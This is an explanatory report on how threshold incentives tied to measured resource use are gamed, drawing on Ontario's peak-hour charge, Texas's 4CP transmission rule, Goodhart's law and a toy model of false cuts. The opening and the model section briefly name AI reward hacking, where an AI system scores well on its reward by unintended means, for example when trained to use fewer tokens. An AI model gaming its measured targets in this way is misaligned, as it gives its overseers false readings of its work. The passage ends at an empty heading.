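# Threshold incentives on measured resource use, and how they are gamed

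## What is a threshold incentive on measured resource use, and what counts as gaming it?

A threshold incentive on measured resource use sets a charge or reward according to which side of a cut-off a measurement falls on. Grid operators use such rules to divide the cost of power stations among factories, and health insurers use them to reward doctors whose patients cost less than expected. AI developers use them to train models to reach answers in fewer tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Lowering the measurement without reducing the underlying cost is usually called gaming, and it is sometimes possible in all these settings.

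"Threshold-based cost-sharing incentive" is a descriptive name, not an established term, and the relevant research is spread across fields that share little vocabulary. Energy economists write about coincident-peak pricing, or charging for use in the hours when the whole system peaks. Public-finance economists write about notches, health economists about shared savings, and AI researchers about reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its reward by means its designers did not intend. Goodhart's law, a 1975 remark about monetary policy, is the closest these fields have to a shared slogan.

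Every scheme of this kind has four parts. The real harm is the cost or damage that the scheme is meant to reduce. Measured use is the reading used as a proxy for that harm. The threshold is a cut-off in either the reading or the time when readings count. The fourth part is a payment or charge that changes at the threshold.

Ontario's Industrial Conservation Initiative, which began in 2011, is a useful example because the Ontario Energy Board's Market Surveillance Panel analyzed it in detail in *The Industrial Conservation Initiative* (2018). The real harm is the expense of building generators to cover a few hours of very high demand. The reading is a large customer's consumption in the five peak hours of a year, each on a different day. The threshold is in time, since those five hours are the measurement window and the other 8,755 do not count. The charge is a share of the Global Adjustment,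 which totaled C$11.9 billion in 2017 and pays mostly for generating capacity. A customer responsible for 1% of demand in the five hours pays 1% of the Global Adjustment over the following 12 months.

Schemes differ in how they tie money to measured use. Ontario's is a cost pool, a fixed sum divided among users by a rule, so the other users pay whatever one user avoids. Other schemes give a discount or reward for staying under a target, paid for by whoever funds the scheme. Many of these need a baseline, which is an estimate of what the user would have used without the incentive. A third design sets a limit, such as a ceiling on government debt, and attaches a penalty or legal duty to crossing it. Money may never change hands under this design, because the user's aim is to stay below the limit.

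Threshold incentives also differ in how the payment changes at the threshold. Suppose a household gets $50 off its bill if it uses no more than 900 kilowatt-hours in a month. The 901st kilowatt-hour then costs $50 plus its ordinary price. This is a notch, a threshold at which the total payment jumps. At what economists call a kink, only the price of each additional unit changes. If the price rises from 10 to 20 cents after the first 900 kilowatt-hours, the 901st costs only 10 cents more than the 900th.

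### Ten users and one bill

Ten factories share a $1,000,000 annual bill for an existing power line. Each pays in proportion to its meter reading in a single hour. Each draws 10 megawatts (MW) in that hour, so each pays $100,000.

The next year, one factory switches off for the hour and starts up again afterwards. Its reading is zero, so it pays nothing. The line still costs $1,000,000, so the other nine factories pay about $111,111 each, which is $11,111 more than before. Together, these increases cover the $100,000 that the tenth factory has stopped paying.

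The same formula gives every factory a reason to halve its reading. A factory pays $52,632 if it halves its reading while the rest do nothing, and $181,818 if it does nothing while the other nine halve theirs. But if all ten halve their readings, their shares stay the same, and each factory still pays $100,000 after giving up half an hour's worth of output.

In Ontario, the Market Surveillance Panel found that five customers connected directly to the transmission grid consumed no electricity in the five peak hours of 2017, and so owed none of the Global Adjustment for the next 12 months. In 2016, a large customer saved about C$520,000 by using one megawatt less in each of the five hours. That is C$104,000 per megawatt-hour, when electricity in an ordinary hour cost about C$16 per megawatt-hour. The Panel estimated that in 2017 the initiative moved C$1.2 billion of cost from large customers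 to households and small businesses, and raised the price those smaller customers paid for electricity by 10%.

Not all of that sum came from factories avoiding the peak. The Panel was comparing the initiative with the older rule, which charged everyone the same amount per megawatt-hour. A factory that runs steadily day and night accounts for less of the peak than of total consumption, so it pays less under the newer rule even if it changes nothing. The Panel saw some merit in this, since steady users do little to cause the peak. But it objected that the rule went too far, because less than 20% of the pool paid for generators that serve the peak, yet a customer with five zeros paid nothing toward the pool.

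Ontario still separates the two classes of customer. *Ontario floats electricity pricing refinements* (Carss, 2025) reported a consultation that December on changing how some customers outside the initiative pay their share. Texas divides its transmission costs on a similar principle.

### How a reading can fall

A low reading can come about in several ways, and the meter does not distinguish between them.

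The user may really have cut its resource use in a way that reduces the harm. For example, a factory that installs better motors draws less power in every hour of the year, so the grid needs less capacity to serve it.

Measured use can also fall through displacement, which means moving use to a time, place, person or form that nobody measures. A factory that switches off for an hour and catches up overnight has displaced its use in time. In Ontario, customers can also displace use in form by running gas-fired generators on their own sites. A factory that does this can use as much electricity as before while drawing less through the meter. Such a generator cost between C$105,000 and C$135,000 a year per megawatt, by the Market Surveillance Panel's estimate, and running it through the five peak hours of 2016 saved C$520,000. In 2017 and 2018, three large customers applied for permission to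 build 44 MW of this generation.

When a scheme pays users to reduce their use, they can raise the baseline against which reductions are measured. New England's grid operator ran a programme that paid companies for using less than their baseline. The Lincoln paper company normally met much of its need from its own generator. FERC (2020), the US federal energy regulator, found that Lincoln turned the generator down by about 3 MW during the five days that set its baseline and bought $10,000 of replacement power. When the generator returned to its usual output, Lincoln appeared to have reduced its use. FERC staff put the resulting payments at $379,016, for a company that "did not reduce load". FERC found that another paper company, Rumford, did the same with 30 to 40 MW.

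Changing the unit or category in which resource use is measured can be enough to meet a threshold, without any physical change. Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, call this "creative categorization". Their largest example is the Private Finance Initiative, under which private contractors borrowed the money to build British schools and hospitals and the government paid them back over 25 to 30 years. This debt did not count against the government's fiscal rules, as it would have if the government had borrowed the money itself. In 2016–17, up to £33 billion of these liabilities lay outside the national accounts measure of debt.

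Some users falsify the measurement. Mondaq's *What Regulators Can't See* describes US enforcement against the firm Ketchup Caddy over fraudulent registrations in a programme that pays for cuts in electricity demand.

Finally, a user can meet the target by chance, as when a machine breaks down on the hottest afternoon of the year or a mild winter cuts a household's heating use. A user whose consumption varies evenly around the target from year to year will come in under it about half the time, and will collect the reward in those years without doing anything to use less.

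### Where gaming begins

Gaming here means lowering measured use without lowering the real harm to match. Raising a baseline also counts, because the payment depends on the gap between the baseline and measured use. Gaming is a matter of degree. The "real share" of a measured reduction, a non-standard term, is the part that comes with a matching fall in harm. If a factory takes 10 MW off the peak and the grid company can therefore build 4 MW less capacity, the real share is 40%. For the factory that switched off for one hour in the ten-user example, it is zero, because the line had already been built. A reward earned by chance is not gaming, because nobody acted to lower use, but it costs whoever funds the reward just as much.

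Under this definition, displacement is sometimes gaming and sometimes the scheme's purpose. IESO's *Industrial Conservation Initiative* (2020), a guide from Ontario's grid operator, explains that the electricity system must be big enough to meet its highest demand, so lower peaks can put off new infrastructure. Moving a factory's work from a hot afternoon to the night is useful if the province would otherwise have to build another power station. The Market Surveillance Panel estimated that in 2016 the initiative reduced demand on the five peak days by an average of 1,200 MW. It had hourly data only for customers connected directly to the transmission grid and had to assume that the rest behaved like them.

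The value of those megawatts depended on how tight supply was. When electricity is plentiful, its market price falls and the Global Adjustment grows to make up what generators fail to earn in the market, which increases the reward for avoiding it. So the incentive to cut peak use was strongest when Ontario had power to spare and weakest when supply was tight, which the Panel called perverse. A factory that did the same thing in the same hour each year could have a high real share in one year and almost none in another.

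Most gaming breaks no rule. The factory that switches off for an hour is responding to the incentive the charge creates. Hood and Piotrowska note that gaming has no single accepted definition. They limit the word to behaviour that is "not unambiguously illegal" and compare it to tax avoidance rather than tax evasion. They repeat an old Soviet cartoon about a factory that met a production target set in tons by making one enormous nail, a real product that no regulation forbade. By their definition, Lincoln was not gaming, since the regulator treated its conduct as fraud and, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013), assessed a penalty of $5 million. Their definition is better for deciding whom to punish, but the wider one, which includes illegal behaviour, is better for deciding whether a scheme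 reduces the harm it targets, because a false reduction does the same damage whether or not it was lawful.

Intent is a poor test for a similar reason. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) define gaming as "reactive subversion", including "hitting the target and missing the point", which suggests a motive. But their analysis of targets in the English health service shows why motives are hard to use as a test. An organisation that reports meeting its target may have done what its controllers wanted, or it may have neglected everything unmeasured, met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or missed it and falsified the figures. Controllers who do not know what sort of people they are dealing with cannot tell from the report alone which of these happened. One example, which a voter raised with Tony Blair during the 2005 election campaign, involved a target for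 general practitioners to see patients within 48 hours. Many local health bodies had responded by refusing to book appointments any further ahead.

Motives are often mixed. The Private Finance Initiative was supported by a respectable argument that private contractors would deliver buildings with fewer delays and cost overruns, but it also kept debt off the books. British politicians and auditors argued for years about which of these was driving its growth. The motive made no difference to the amount missing from the books, which was £33 billion.

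### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, commented at a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." In *Goodhart's law* (2018), his short account of the episode, he calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

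The best-known version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart did not write it. Hood and Piotrowska trace it to a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was following an earlier formulation by Keith Hoskin. It is catchier and stronger than the original, since Goodhart claimed only a tendency in statistical relationships. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant think that wide use may have left the term ambiguous, and they sort the failures it refers to into four variants.

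They also point out that Campbell's law arguably came first. Donald Campbell held that the more a quantitative social indicator is used in decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Lincoln's case shows both effects. Its false baseline misled the grid operator and, by FERC's account, led the paper company to spend $10,000 on electricity that its own working generator could have produced.

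## How do large electricity users in Texas cut their share of grid costs without cutting the costs?

Texas divides the cost of its high-voltage power lines much as Ontario divides its Global Adjustment, but measures use over shorter intervals. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, identifies the 15 minutes of highest demand in each month from June through September. A large user's share of the year's transmission cost depends on how much power it draws in those four intervals. The rule is usually called 4CP, short for "four coincident peaks."

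### How the 4CP rule works

The companies that own the lines add up what they spend on them, plus a return on investment that the state regulator allows. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Proposal for Publication of Amendments* (2026) shows the existing rule next to its intended replacement. Under the existing wording, an owner's rate is its approved cost divided by ERCOT's average demand over the four peaks. Local distribution utilities pay that rate on their own average demand in the previous year's four peaks, and they recover the money from their customers. For a large customer, the result comes down to this:

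charge = total cost × own use at the peak ÷ system use at the peak

Both uses are averages over the four intervals. Because of the lag, what a factory does this August changes what it pays next year.

As in Ontario, the threshold depends on when a user draws electricity. Use during the four intervals, which total one hour, counts toward a whole year's bill. Use in the other 8,759 hours of the year adds nothing to the charge, even just before an interval opens. There is no amount of electricity that a user has to stay under, and going from 100 MW to 99 MW at the peak saves about as much as going from 1 MW to zero.

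Households have little chance to reduce their share this way. Three electricity retailers recall in REPAIR's *Comments of Retail Electric Providers for Affordable Innovative Rates* that small customers had no smart meters when Texas adopted the method, so nobody could bill them for their use in a particular quarter of an hour. Regulators instead assign a share of grid costs to residential customers as a class, and each household pays part of it.

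### A 100 MW site

In a 2026 filing with the commission, electricity retailers put the saving at $68,550 a year for each megawatt kept off the peaks. *Modeling Coincident Peak Pricing in Electricity Markets* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses ERCOT's own data and reports a total cost of about $5.72 billion and nearly the same charge, about $67,000 per megawatt-hour. The charge per megawatt is equal to this, since one megawatt switched off for four quarter-hours is one megawatt-hour.

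At $68,550 per megawatt, a site that draws 100 MW around the clock pays a transmission charge of about $6.9 million a year. If it switches off in all four intervals, its average reading is zero and it pays nothing. If it switches off in only three, its average is 25 MW and it pays about $1.7 million. If it knew the four intervals in advance, it would give up 100 of the 876,000 megawatt-hours it uses in a year.

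The lines that serve the site must still carry 100 MW in every other hour, so they cannot be built smaller. Other users pay the $6.9 million that the site avoids. Spread over about 85,000 MW of demand, this adds about $80, or roughly 0.1%, to a charge of $68,550 per megawatt, which other customers are unlikely to notice. The increase is larger when many sites do the same. According to Zhang and colleagues, ERCOT counted about 4,479 MW of large flexible loads in 2023, most of them already responding to prices or peaks. If 5,000 MW of such users cut their demand from full to zero in all four intervals, they would avoid about $340 million a year, and the charge per megawatt for everyone else would rise by about 6%.

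Individual savings can be much larger than this example. CNA's *US data centers slash electric bills with brief demand cuts* reports an estimate by NRG Energy, a Houston power company, that a large data center in Texas can save $33.4 million by staying off the grid for one hour a year. At the retailers' rate, a site would have to be nearly 500 MW to save that much. The data center can stay off the grid by using less power or, like the Ontario customers with their own gas-fired generators, by starting its backup supply.

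ERCOT cannot announce the peaks in advance, because nobody knows which interval was the month's highest until the month is over. Large users therefore pay forecasting firms for alerts and switch off on every day that looks likely to bring a peak. Zhang and colleagues cite research on Ontario's scheme which found that even with the best forecasting methods, a user had to cut back ten or more times to be sure of avoiding certain peaks. Suppose the 100 MW site shuts down for two hours on each of 15 afternoons. It forgoes 3,000 megawatt-hours and saves $6.9 million, or close to $2,300 for each megawatt-hour. That is very likely worthwhile for a bitcoin mine, which can stop and start within minutes, but may not be for a factory that has to keep a furnace hot.

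### What the regulator's staff and the grid operator found

A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, required the commission to review how it charges for transmission and to amend its rules by 31 December 2026. The commission's staff published a draft report in March 2026. According to Mondaq's *Request For Comments On Texas PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery* (2026), staff found that some sophisticated industrial customers can cut their demand quickly and so lower their transmission bills "without a commensurate reduction in the system costs they cause". Staff expected the problem to grow with the arrival of crypto mines and certain kinds of data center. These users need a lot of new transmission, and they can shut down at short notice with little harm to their business.

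Staff complained that the fifteen-minute window was probably too narrow for a price signal, and that measuring use only in four summer months leaves out the shortages Texas has in winter.

ERCOT asked the consultancy Charles River Associates to examine the same incentive from the operator's side. The consultants concluded that 4CP gives users a stronger reason to cut demand than anything else in the ERCOT region, including ERCOT's own programmes for reducing demand. Collins (2026) presented their report to ERCOT's board in April, in *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response*.

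Large users can also earn money by standing ready as "responsive reserve", which means they must cut their demand within ten minutes when the grid needs it. According to the report, the average price in 2025 ranged from $1.54 per megawatt per hour in September to $5.63 in May. A user that stood ready all year would have earned about $24,000 per megawatt, but avoiding power use in the four quarter-hours that set its share of grid costs was worth nearly three times as much.

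The consultants object that the grid is not always closest to running short when demand is highest. The strain depends on net load, which is the demand left after subtracting wind and solar output. For example, demand might reach 85,000 MW at five in the afternoon while wind and solar provide 20,000 MW, so other power stations must supply 65,000 MW. By nine in the evening, demand might have fallen to 78,000 MW, but the sun would have set and wind might provide only 8,000 MW, so the other stations would have to supply 70,000 MW. A site that switches off at five and catches up at nine would avoid the 4CP charge but slightly increase net load when it is already at its highest for the day.

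Charles River Associates wrote that the two kinds of peak "do not always align". ERCOT reported in its slides that 4CP brings large reductions in summer peak hours but not at net-load peaks, which also occur in the evening and outside the summer. This is a fair criticism of 4CP as a tool for preventing shortages, but a weaker one of 4CP as a way to divide transmission costs, which is what the rule was written to do. The consultants acknowledged that it wasn't designed to meet ERCOT's operational needs. Cutting demand at five in the afternoon might still reduce strain on a transmission line, even if it doesn't help the power supply at nine in the evening.

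Avoiding the peak also harms the electricity market. During a likely peak, a large user faces the price of electricity plus the transmission charge, while a power station receives only the electricity price. So a factory may switch off when electricity costs $100 per megawatt-hour, even though it would have paid $1,000 for the electricity alone. Zhang and colleagues point out that this pushes down the market price, which reduces what generators earn and may discourage companies from building new plants. If the plants that go unbuilt are the kind Texas needs in the evening, when supply is tight, avoiding the peak could do more harm over time.

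### When everyone avoids the same peak

When several thousand megawatts of demand are flexible, the users who avoid the peak also affect when it occurs. The example of the 100 MW site left out this effect by treating the peak as fixed.

The smallest version of the problem in Zhang and colleagues' paper has two users and two periods. Homes and shops use 100 MW in each period, and each of the two users runs a 10 MW machine in one period or the other. If both choose the first period, demand is 120 MW and then 100 MW. Each sees that the first period is the peak and moves to the second, where demand rises to 120 MW. The peak is as high as before, and both users now have a reason to move back. If they had chosen different periods, demand would have been 110 MW in both, and neither would have gained by changing.

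The outcome depends on how much background demand differs between the two periods. If the difference exceeds the flexible users' combined demand, they can all leave the high period without creating a new peak. The peak does fall, but they pay nothing for the grid, and homes and shops pay for all of it. If the difference is smaller, one user's move can shift the peak and prompt the other to move, and there may be no stable outcome. Zhang and colleagues expect power systems to drift from the first situation toward the second as flexible users grow.

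A larger simulation then used data from ERCOT's peak day in 2023. Five identical users began with a steady 1,000 MW each. They could move demand around the day in 15-minute steps, but each had to consume the same total by midnight and stay below a set maximum. The simulation compared two ways of reacting. Under "best response", each user assumes the others will keep doing what they are doing now and picks its own cheapest schedule. Under "fictitious play", each user reacts to the average of what the others have done so far. Averaging makes users change their schedules less abruptly, since they are less likely to all move into an interval at once because it was empty a moment ago.

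Fictitious play lowered the system's peak in every run, by 5.53% on average. Best response lowered it by only 2.15% on average, with much more variation, and raised it by 1.08% in the worst runs, where no user could go above 1,200 MW. Each user had only 200 MW of headroom in those runs, so they all needed many hours to make up the use they had missed, and they crowded into the same hours. When the maximum was 1,800 MW, best response cut the peak by about 4.2%. Splitting the same 5,000 MW among more users, up to 15, made little difference.

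The best and worst results are both close to the limit of what the five users could do. Together they made up a little under 6% of peak demand, so the best result, a cut of 5.85%, means that nearly all of them were off the grid at the peak. They would then have paid almost nothing toward grid costs, so the run that lowers the peak most also shifts the most cost from the flexible users to everyone else. In the worst result, the peak rose by 1.08%, or about 900 MW. With 200 MW of headroom each, the five users could have added at most 1,000 MW.

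Crowding returns when users share a forecast. In another set of runs, a forecaster ranked the eight intervals most likely to contain the peak, and users shut down completely in the top two and partly in some of the others. A naive forecaster, who ranked the intervals by ordinary demand, reduced the original peak but caused new ones in the nearby intervals where users had moved. A forecaster who allowed for the users' response did better. Having some users follow each forecaster worked best, because the two groups did not crowd into the same intervals. Zhang and colleagues suggest that grid operators publish smoothed probabilities of a peak, updated as rolling averages, to encourage the calmer kind of response.

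The percentages are not reliable forecasts for Texas. The simulated users are identical and pay nothing to shut down or restart. The model also assumes that nobody was avoiding the peak on the 2023 peak day, though real users certainly were. A more reliable finding is that the same charge, applied to the same users, can lower or raise the peak depending on how they form their guesses.

### The case for 4CP

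Avoiding the peak is legal, and for many years it was considered a success. Zarnikau and Thal (2013) found in *The response of large industrial energy consumers* that these consumers cut their demand by up to 4% during peak intervals, and judged that the price design worked. As in Ontario, the case for such a charge is that lower peaks can delay new construction.

The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, makes the same argument about its members. It told CNA that grid operators "can count on those reductions in planning", so operators can build less and costs fall for all customers.

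The 2013 result is hard to apply to the users the commission now worries about. A factory that cuts 4% still pays 96% of its share. At today's rate, a 100 MW factory would save about $270,000 that way, while a site can save $6.9 million by shutting down completely. Zarnikau and Thal also measured how much demand fell, not how much money the grid companies saved as a result.

Lower peak use saves grid companies almost nothing on lines that already stand, as with the ten factories' line. It could save them a lot on future lines, but only if planners are willing not to build them. A user that usually avoids the peak by choice may still draw its full 100 MW during one, because it has a valuable job to finish or its forecaster picked the wrong afternoon, and a cautious planner will build for that. If the site instead signed a contract to be off whenever the grid operator asked, the planner could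 build less and the real share would be higher.

The line to the site itself has to carry 100 MW whatever happens at the system's peak, but a lower peak might postpone some of the large lines between regions, which carry everyone's power. So some of a 4CP reduction is probably a real saving, contrary to what the simple example suggests, but no one has produced a good estimate of how much for Texas. Zhang and colleagues add that a new line is often an alternative to a new power station nearby, so avoiding the line is worthwhile only if the power station does not cost more.

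### The twelve-peak proposal

Texas regulators first looked for ways to keep the incentive while limiting how much a user could gain from it. In May, Webb (2026) reported in *Texas regulators pitch grid cost revamp for data centers* that commission staff wanted to make certain large users pay a minimum amount toward the grid and to change the reward for cutting use at the peak. The formal proposal followed in July, with comments due by 11 August.

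The proposal would replace the four peaks with twelve, one for each month from October to September, and measure each over 30 minutes. The winter months would count for the first time. To avoid the charge entirely, a user would have to be off for at least six hours a year, up from one. At the present rate per megawatt, each megawatt-hour avoided would save about $11,000, down from $68,550, and missing one peak would cost the 100 MW site about $570,000, down from $1.7 million.

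That weakens the incentive without removing it, since $11,000 is still many times the usual price of electricity. The rate per megawatt would also rise somewhat, because the same total cost would be divided by a lower average demand once the milder months were included. A site that was off in all twelve intervals would still have a reading of zero.

Under the proposed minimum billing demand, a large user would pay for at least a set amount of demand, whatever its meter showed at the peaks, so it could not cut its charge to zero. The commission proposed to fix this minimum for 20 years, compared with 10 to 15 in staff's March draft. Billing would start as soon as the service was available, even if the customer had not yet switched anything on. If the minimum for the 100 MW site were its full contracted demand, it would owe $6.9 million a year at today's rate, and shutting down at the peak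 would no longer reduce that charge.

The charge would then also give it no reason to help at the peak when help was useful. The Public Utility Commission of Texas seems to have recognized this problem, because it asked for comments on gentler versions. One would base the minimum on a percentage of the user's contracted or highest demand in the previous year. Another would combine contracted or highest demand with demand at the twelve peaks. If the two had equal weight, a 100 MW site that avoided every peak would pay for 50 MW, or about $3.4 million, and would keep half its present incentive. The commission also asked how planners should treat a customer that has reserved capacity without using it, and the defence of peak avoidance depends on the answer.

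The minimum is also meant to protect other customers if a data center requests lines and then never uses them. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that requests waiting to join the grid in August 2026 totaled more than 474,000 MW, compared with an all-time peak of a little over 90,000 MW. The commission's chair, Thomas Gleeson, said in June that much of that demand would never come. Under 4CP, a project that never switches on has a reading of zero and pays nothing through this charge, however much the grid companies have built for it.

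### Objections and forecasts

Google complained to the commission in August about a scenario in which it would pay about $1.4 billion in transmission charges over 20 years, according to CNA. Spread evenly, this is $70 million a year, which is what about 1,000 MW of billed demand would cost at the present rate, so the total is large because of the amount of power involved. Google would have a stronger objection to the length of the commitment, because a company that promises to pay for 20 years risks needing less power in ten.

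The retailers behind REPAIR (Base Power, Octopus Energy and Tesla's Texas electricity business) had nearly the opposite complaint and wanted households to share in the rewards for avoiding the peak. They estimated that a reform of this kind would return more than $250 a year to each residential customer, whether there were four peaks or twelve. At $68.55 per kilowatt, a home could save that much by using about 3.6 kilowatts less during the four peaks, which is plausible for a house with a battery or a large air conditioner. But part of the $250 would be added to other customers' bills, for the same reason that the ten factories in the earlier example gained nothing when they all halved their readings. The retailers also have a commercial interest, since Tesla and Base Power supply home batteries.

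Oncor, the largest transmission and distribution company in Texas, expected households to save money if the commission adopted its reforms. Kovaleski, in *Oncor analysis projects $1.2B in Texas residential transmission savings over 10 years*, reported the company's estimate from November 2026. If 60,000 MW of new large users arrived and companies spent $33 billion on transmission, a residential customer would pay about $35 a year less than otherwise. With 35,000 MW of new users and $24 billion of spending, the saving would be about $15.50. Oncor said the estimate was not a forecast of rates and left out other transmission spending. The estimate also combines the effect of the new rules with the effect of having many new customers to share the bill, so it does not show how much of the saving would come from ending 4CP.

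The new formula would not settle every dispute about who pays. In August, Texas was set to make large data centers pay for the wires that connect them, but it was still undecided whether they must also pay directly for the wider grid work they make necessary (Masum, 2026, *Who Pays for the High-Powered Grid that Data Centers Need?*). The commission adopted a separate rule on connections in September. That rule was softer than its March draft, dropping a non-refundable fee and giving developers more time to meet their deadlines (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

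The replacement for 4CP was still a proposal in November 2026. In the latest step on record, the commission's staff filed further changes to the twelve-peak rules, including a deadline for utilities to switch. Ring, in *Latest Texas PUC Staff Transmission Cost Recovery Rules*, pointed out that staff had presented these as edits to the published proposal, not as a draft for adoption. Staff had also released a standard contract for large users that would base a customer's minimum billing demand on the peak demand it contracts for. Comments on the contract were due on 14 December. The commissioners were scheduled to meet on 17 December, two weeks before the legal deadline.

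## Why does use gather just below a threshold?

Under the 4CP rule in Texas, a large user saves about the same amount for each megawatt it takes off the peak. Many other schemes have a notch, meaning they pay the whole reward once a reading falls to a set level. When researchers plot readings from these schemes, they often find what economists call bunching, with too many users just on the favorable side of the threshold and too few on the other side.

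A user slightly above the threshold can gain a lot from a small cut, while a user already below it gains nothing by cutting further. It is harder to say how much of the cut is real. The model below is an illustration made for this report, with arbitrary numbers.

### A model with two ways to cut

An agent (a person, firm or AI system) starts with a reading R units above the threshold and earns 10 if it brings the reading down to the threshold. It can make a real cut, a, which lowers the harm by the same amount, or a false cut, g, which does not lower the harm at all. The costs are:

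real cut: 2a²

false cut: g²/2

Because the costs are squared, each additional unit is harder to cut than the last. A household might start by turning off lights that nobody needs and end by turning off the heating. False cuts cost less, at 0.5 for the first whole unit compared with 2 for a real one.

To earn the reward, the agent needs a + g = R, and it looks for the cheapest mix. At any point, a little more real cutting costs 4a per unit and a little more false cutting costs g per unit. If one of these were lower, the agent could save by doing more of that and less of the other, so the cheapest mix has 4a = g. This gives:

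a = R/5 and g = 4R/5

For every agent that takes part, one fifth of the reduction is real. Agents make some real cuts because cutting the first fraction of a unit costs almost nothing.

For an agent R units above the threshold, the total cost of real and false cuts is 2(R/5)² + (4R/5)²/2 = 0.4R². This reaches 10 when R is 5, so agents up to 5 units above the threshold make cuts and those farther away do nothing. If false cuts were impossible, the cost would be 2R² and the limit would be 2.24 units.

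Now suppose that agents are spread evenly above the threshold, one for each unit of R. Adding up their cuts gives these totals:

| | False cuts impossible | False cuts possible |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest agent to take part | 2.24 | 5 |
| Measured cut | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Real cut | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Payout | about 22 | 50 |
| Agents' own costs | about 7.5 | about 16.7 |

The total real cut is the same because two effects cancel out. Agents close to the threshold make only a fifth of the real cuts they would otherwise have made. But false cuts also make the reward worth pursuing for agents between 2.24 and 5 units away, who each make a small real cut instead of none. Whoever funds the scheme pays 20 for each unit of real reduction instead of about 9. An official who sees only the readings would think the scheme had become five times as effective.

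This result depends on where agents start and how steeply costs rise. If all the agents were within 2 units of the threshold, false cuts would bring in no newcomers, and the real cut would fall from 2 to 0.4. If they were all between 3 and 5 units away, the real cut would rise from zero to 1.6. If both costs rose with the cube of the cut, the evenly spread agents would make somewhat larger real cuts in total when false cuts were possible. If costs rose less steeply than the square, they would make smaller ones. The payout also excludes agents that started below the threshold, who would collect 10 each for doing nothing.

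### Giving up and relaxing

In the model, an agent that starts 4.9 units above the threshold cuts its use by all 4.9 units, but one that starts 5.1 units above it cuts nothing. The largest cuts therefore come from agents that would cut nothing if they started slightly higher.

Runners in a 100-mile race behave similarly. Grant's *The Essential Economics of Threshold-Based Incentives* studies the Western States 100 in California, which awards a medal to anyone who finishes in under 24 hours. Among 3,991 finishers between 1986 and 2006, 97 came in during the last ten minutes before the cut-off and only 19 in the ten minutes after it. Grant predicted each runner's finishing time from their time at the sixth checkpoint, around nightfall, and looked for runners who beat the prediction. Those who were nearly thirty minutes behind the pace for a medal took about 3% off their predicted times by running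 the second part of the race almost a minute per mile faster. Runners who were further behind neither sped up nor slowed down from discouragement.

Grant's theory adds uncertainty, which the simple model leaves out. A household can't know its exact reading in advance, because the weather may change, so cutting use only improves its chance of finishing below the threshold. The value of cutting one more unit therefore follows a bell curve in expected use, centered on the threshold. If the reward is 10 and the random error in the reading has a standard deviation of 2, cutting one more unit is worth about 2.0 to a household that expects to land exactly on the threshold, 1.2 to one that expects to be two units away on either side, and less than 0.1 at five units away. Households that expect to pass narrowly therefore cut a little more to be safe, which Grant calls "precautionary effort," while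 those well below the threshold have almost no reason to cut further.

Agents far above the threshold have little incentive to cut their use because they are unlikely to reach it. For example, a household whose use has just risen because of a new baby may see no point in trying for a rebate like California's, which required a fixed percentage cut.

Agents below the threshold may let their use rise, although the threshold alone gives them no reason to. If the scheme replaced a charge on every unit, they have lost that reason to save. They may also benefit from using more of their allowance. A factory that expects to end the year well under its limit can do some of January's work in December. This makes next year's limit easier to meet, with no penalty this year.

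Sales quotas create a similar timing problem. In *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, Oyer (1998) found that manufacturers tend to sell more at the end of their financial year and less at the start, and linked this to pay schemes with quotas and bonuses. A salesperson who is just short of a quota in December has a strong reason to offer a customer a discount for buying now instead of in January. The company may then earn less on its sales without selling any more over the two years.

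### Paying a flat rate

A scheme could instead pay a flat rate p for each unit cut, with no threshold. The agent then makes real cuts until the next one costs more than p, so 4a = p, and makes false cuts until g = p. The real cut is p/4, the false cut is p, and the real share is still one fifth. Every agent lowers its reading by the same amount wherever it started, so no pile or gap forms, but false cuts are no less attractive relative to real ones than before.

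A flat rate can still be much cheaper. Suppose ten agents are spread over the first 10 units above the threshold. At a rate of 1, each makes a real cut of 0.25 and a false cut of 1. The totals are 2.5 real and 12.5 measured, the same as under the threshold scheme, but the payout is 12.5 instead of 50. The threshold scheme was expensive because it paid 10 even to an agent that had only one unit to cut. But a flat rate requires a baseline for every agent, which encourages the kind of inflation seen at Lincoln.

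*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1987) gave the best-known theoretical argument for flat rates. In its model, a principal, such as an employer, sees only totals like revenue, cost or profit. Under particular assumptions about risk attitudes and the randomness of results, the best pay scheme is a linear function of those totals. Holmstrom and Milgrom attributed this partly to the agent's many options, which let the agent "undermine and exploit complicated, nonlinear functions of the accounting aggregates."

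An agent facing an annual threshold can check its position in July and then ease off, save more or give up accordingly. Under a flat rate, it would earn the same for saving a unit in August whatever its position in July.

Jensen (2003) made a related case against budget targets in *Paying People to Lie*. He argued that when a bonus depends on meeting a budget, managers lie while negotiating the budget and then game the results to meet it. He recommended pay that rises in a straight line with performance, whatever the target, so that managers would gain nothing by moving sales between years or arguing for an easy target. But this would not stop the false cuts in the model, which make up four fifths of the measured reduction under either scheme.

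Thresholds also have some advantages. Grant compared a pass mark with publishing each agent's measured performance to a market that pays for it. When the measurement has a lot of error, buyers discount it, so an agent earns less than the full value of any improvement. A pass mark can restore some of the lost incentive because agents who pass are noticeably better on average than those who fail. This works best when the stakes are mild. If they are very high, most agents are either sure to pass or resigned to failing, and a higher reward changes little. The argument is weaker for an electricity company, which can choose its own rate per unit and raise it if customers respond too little.

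### When the reading covers only part of the job

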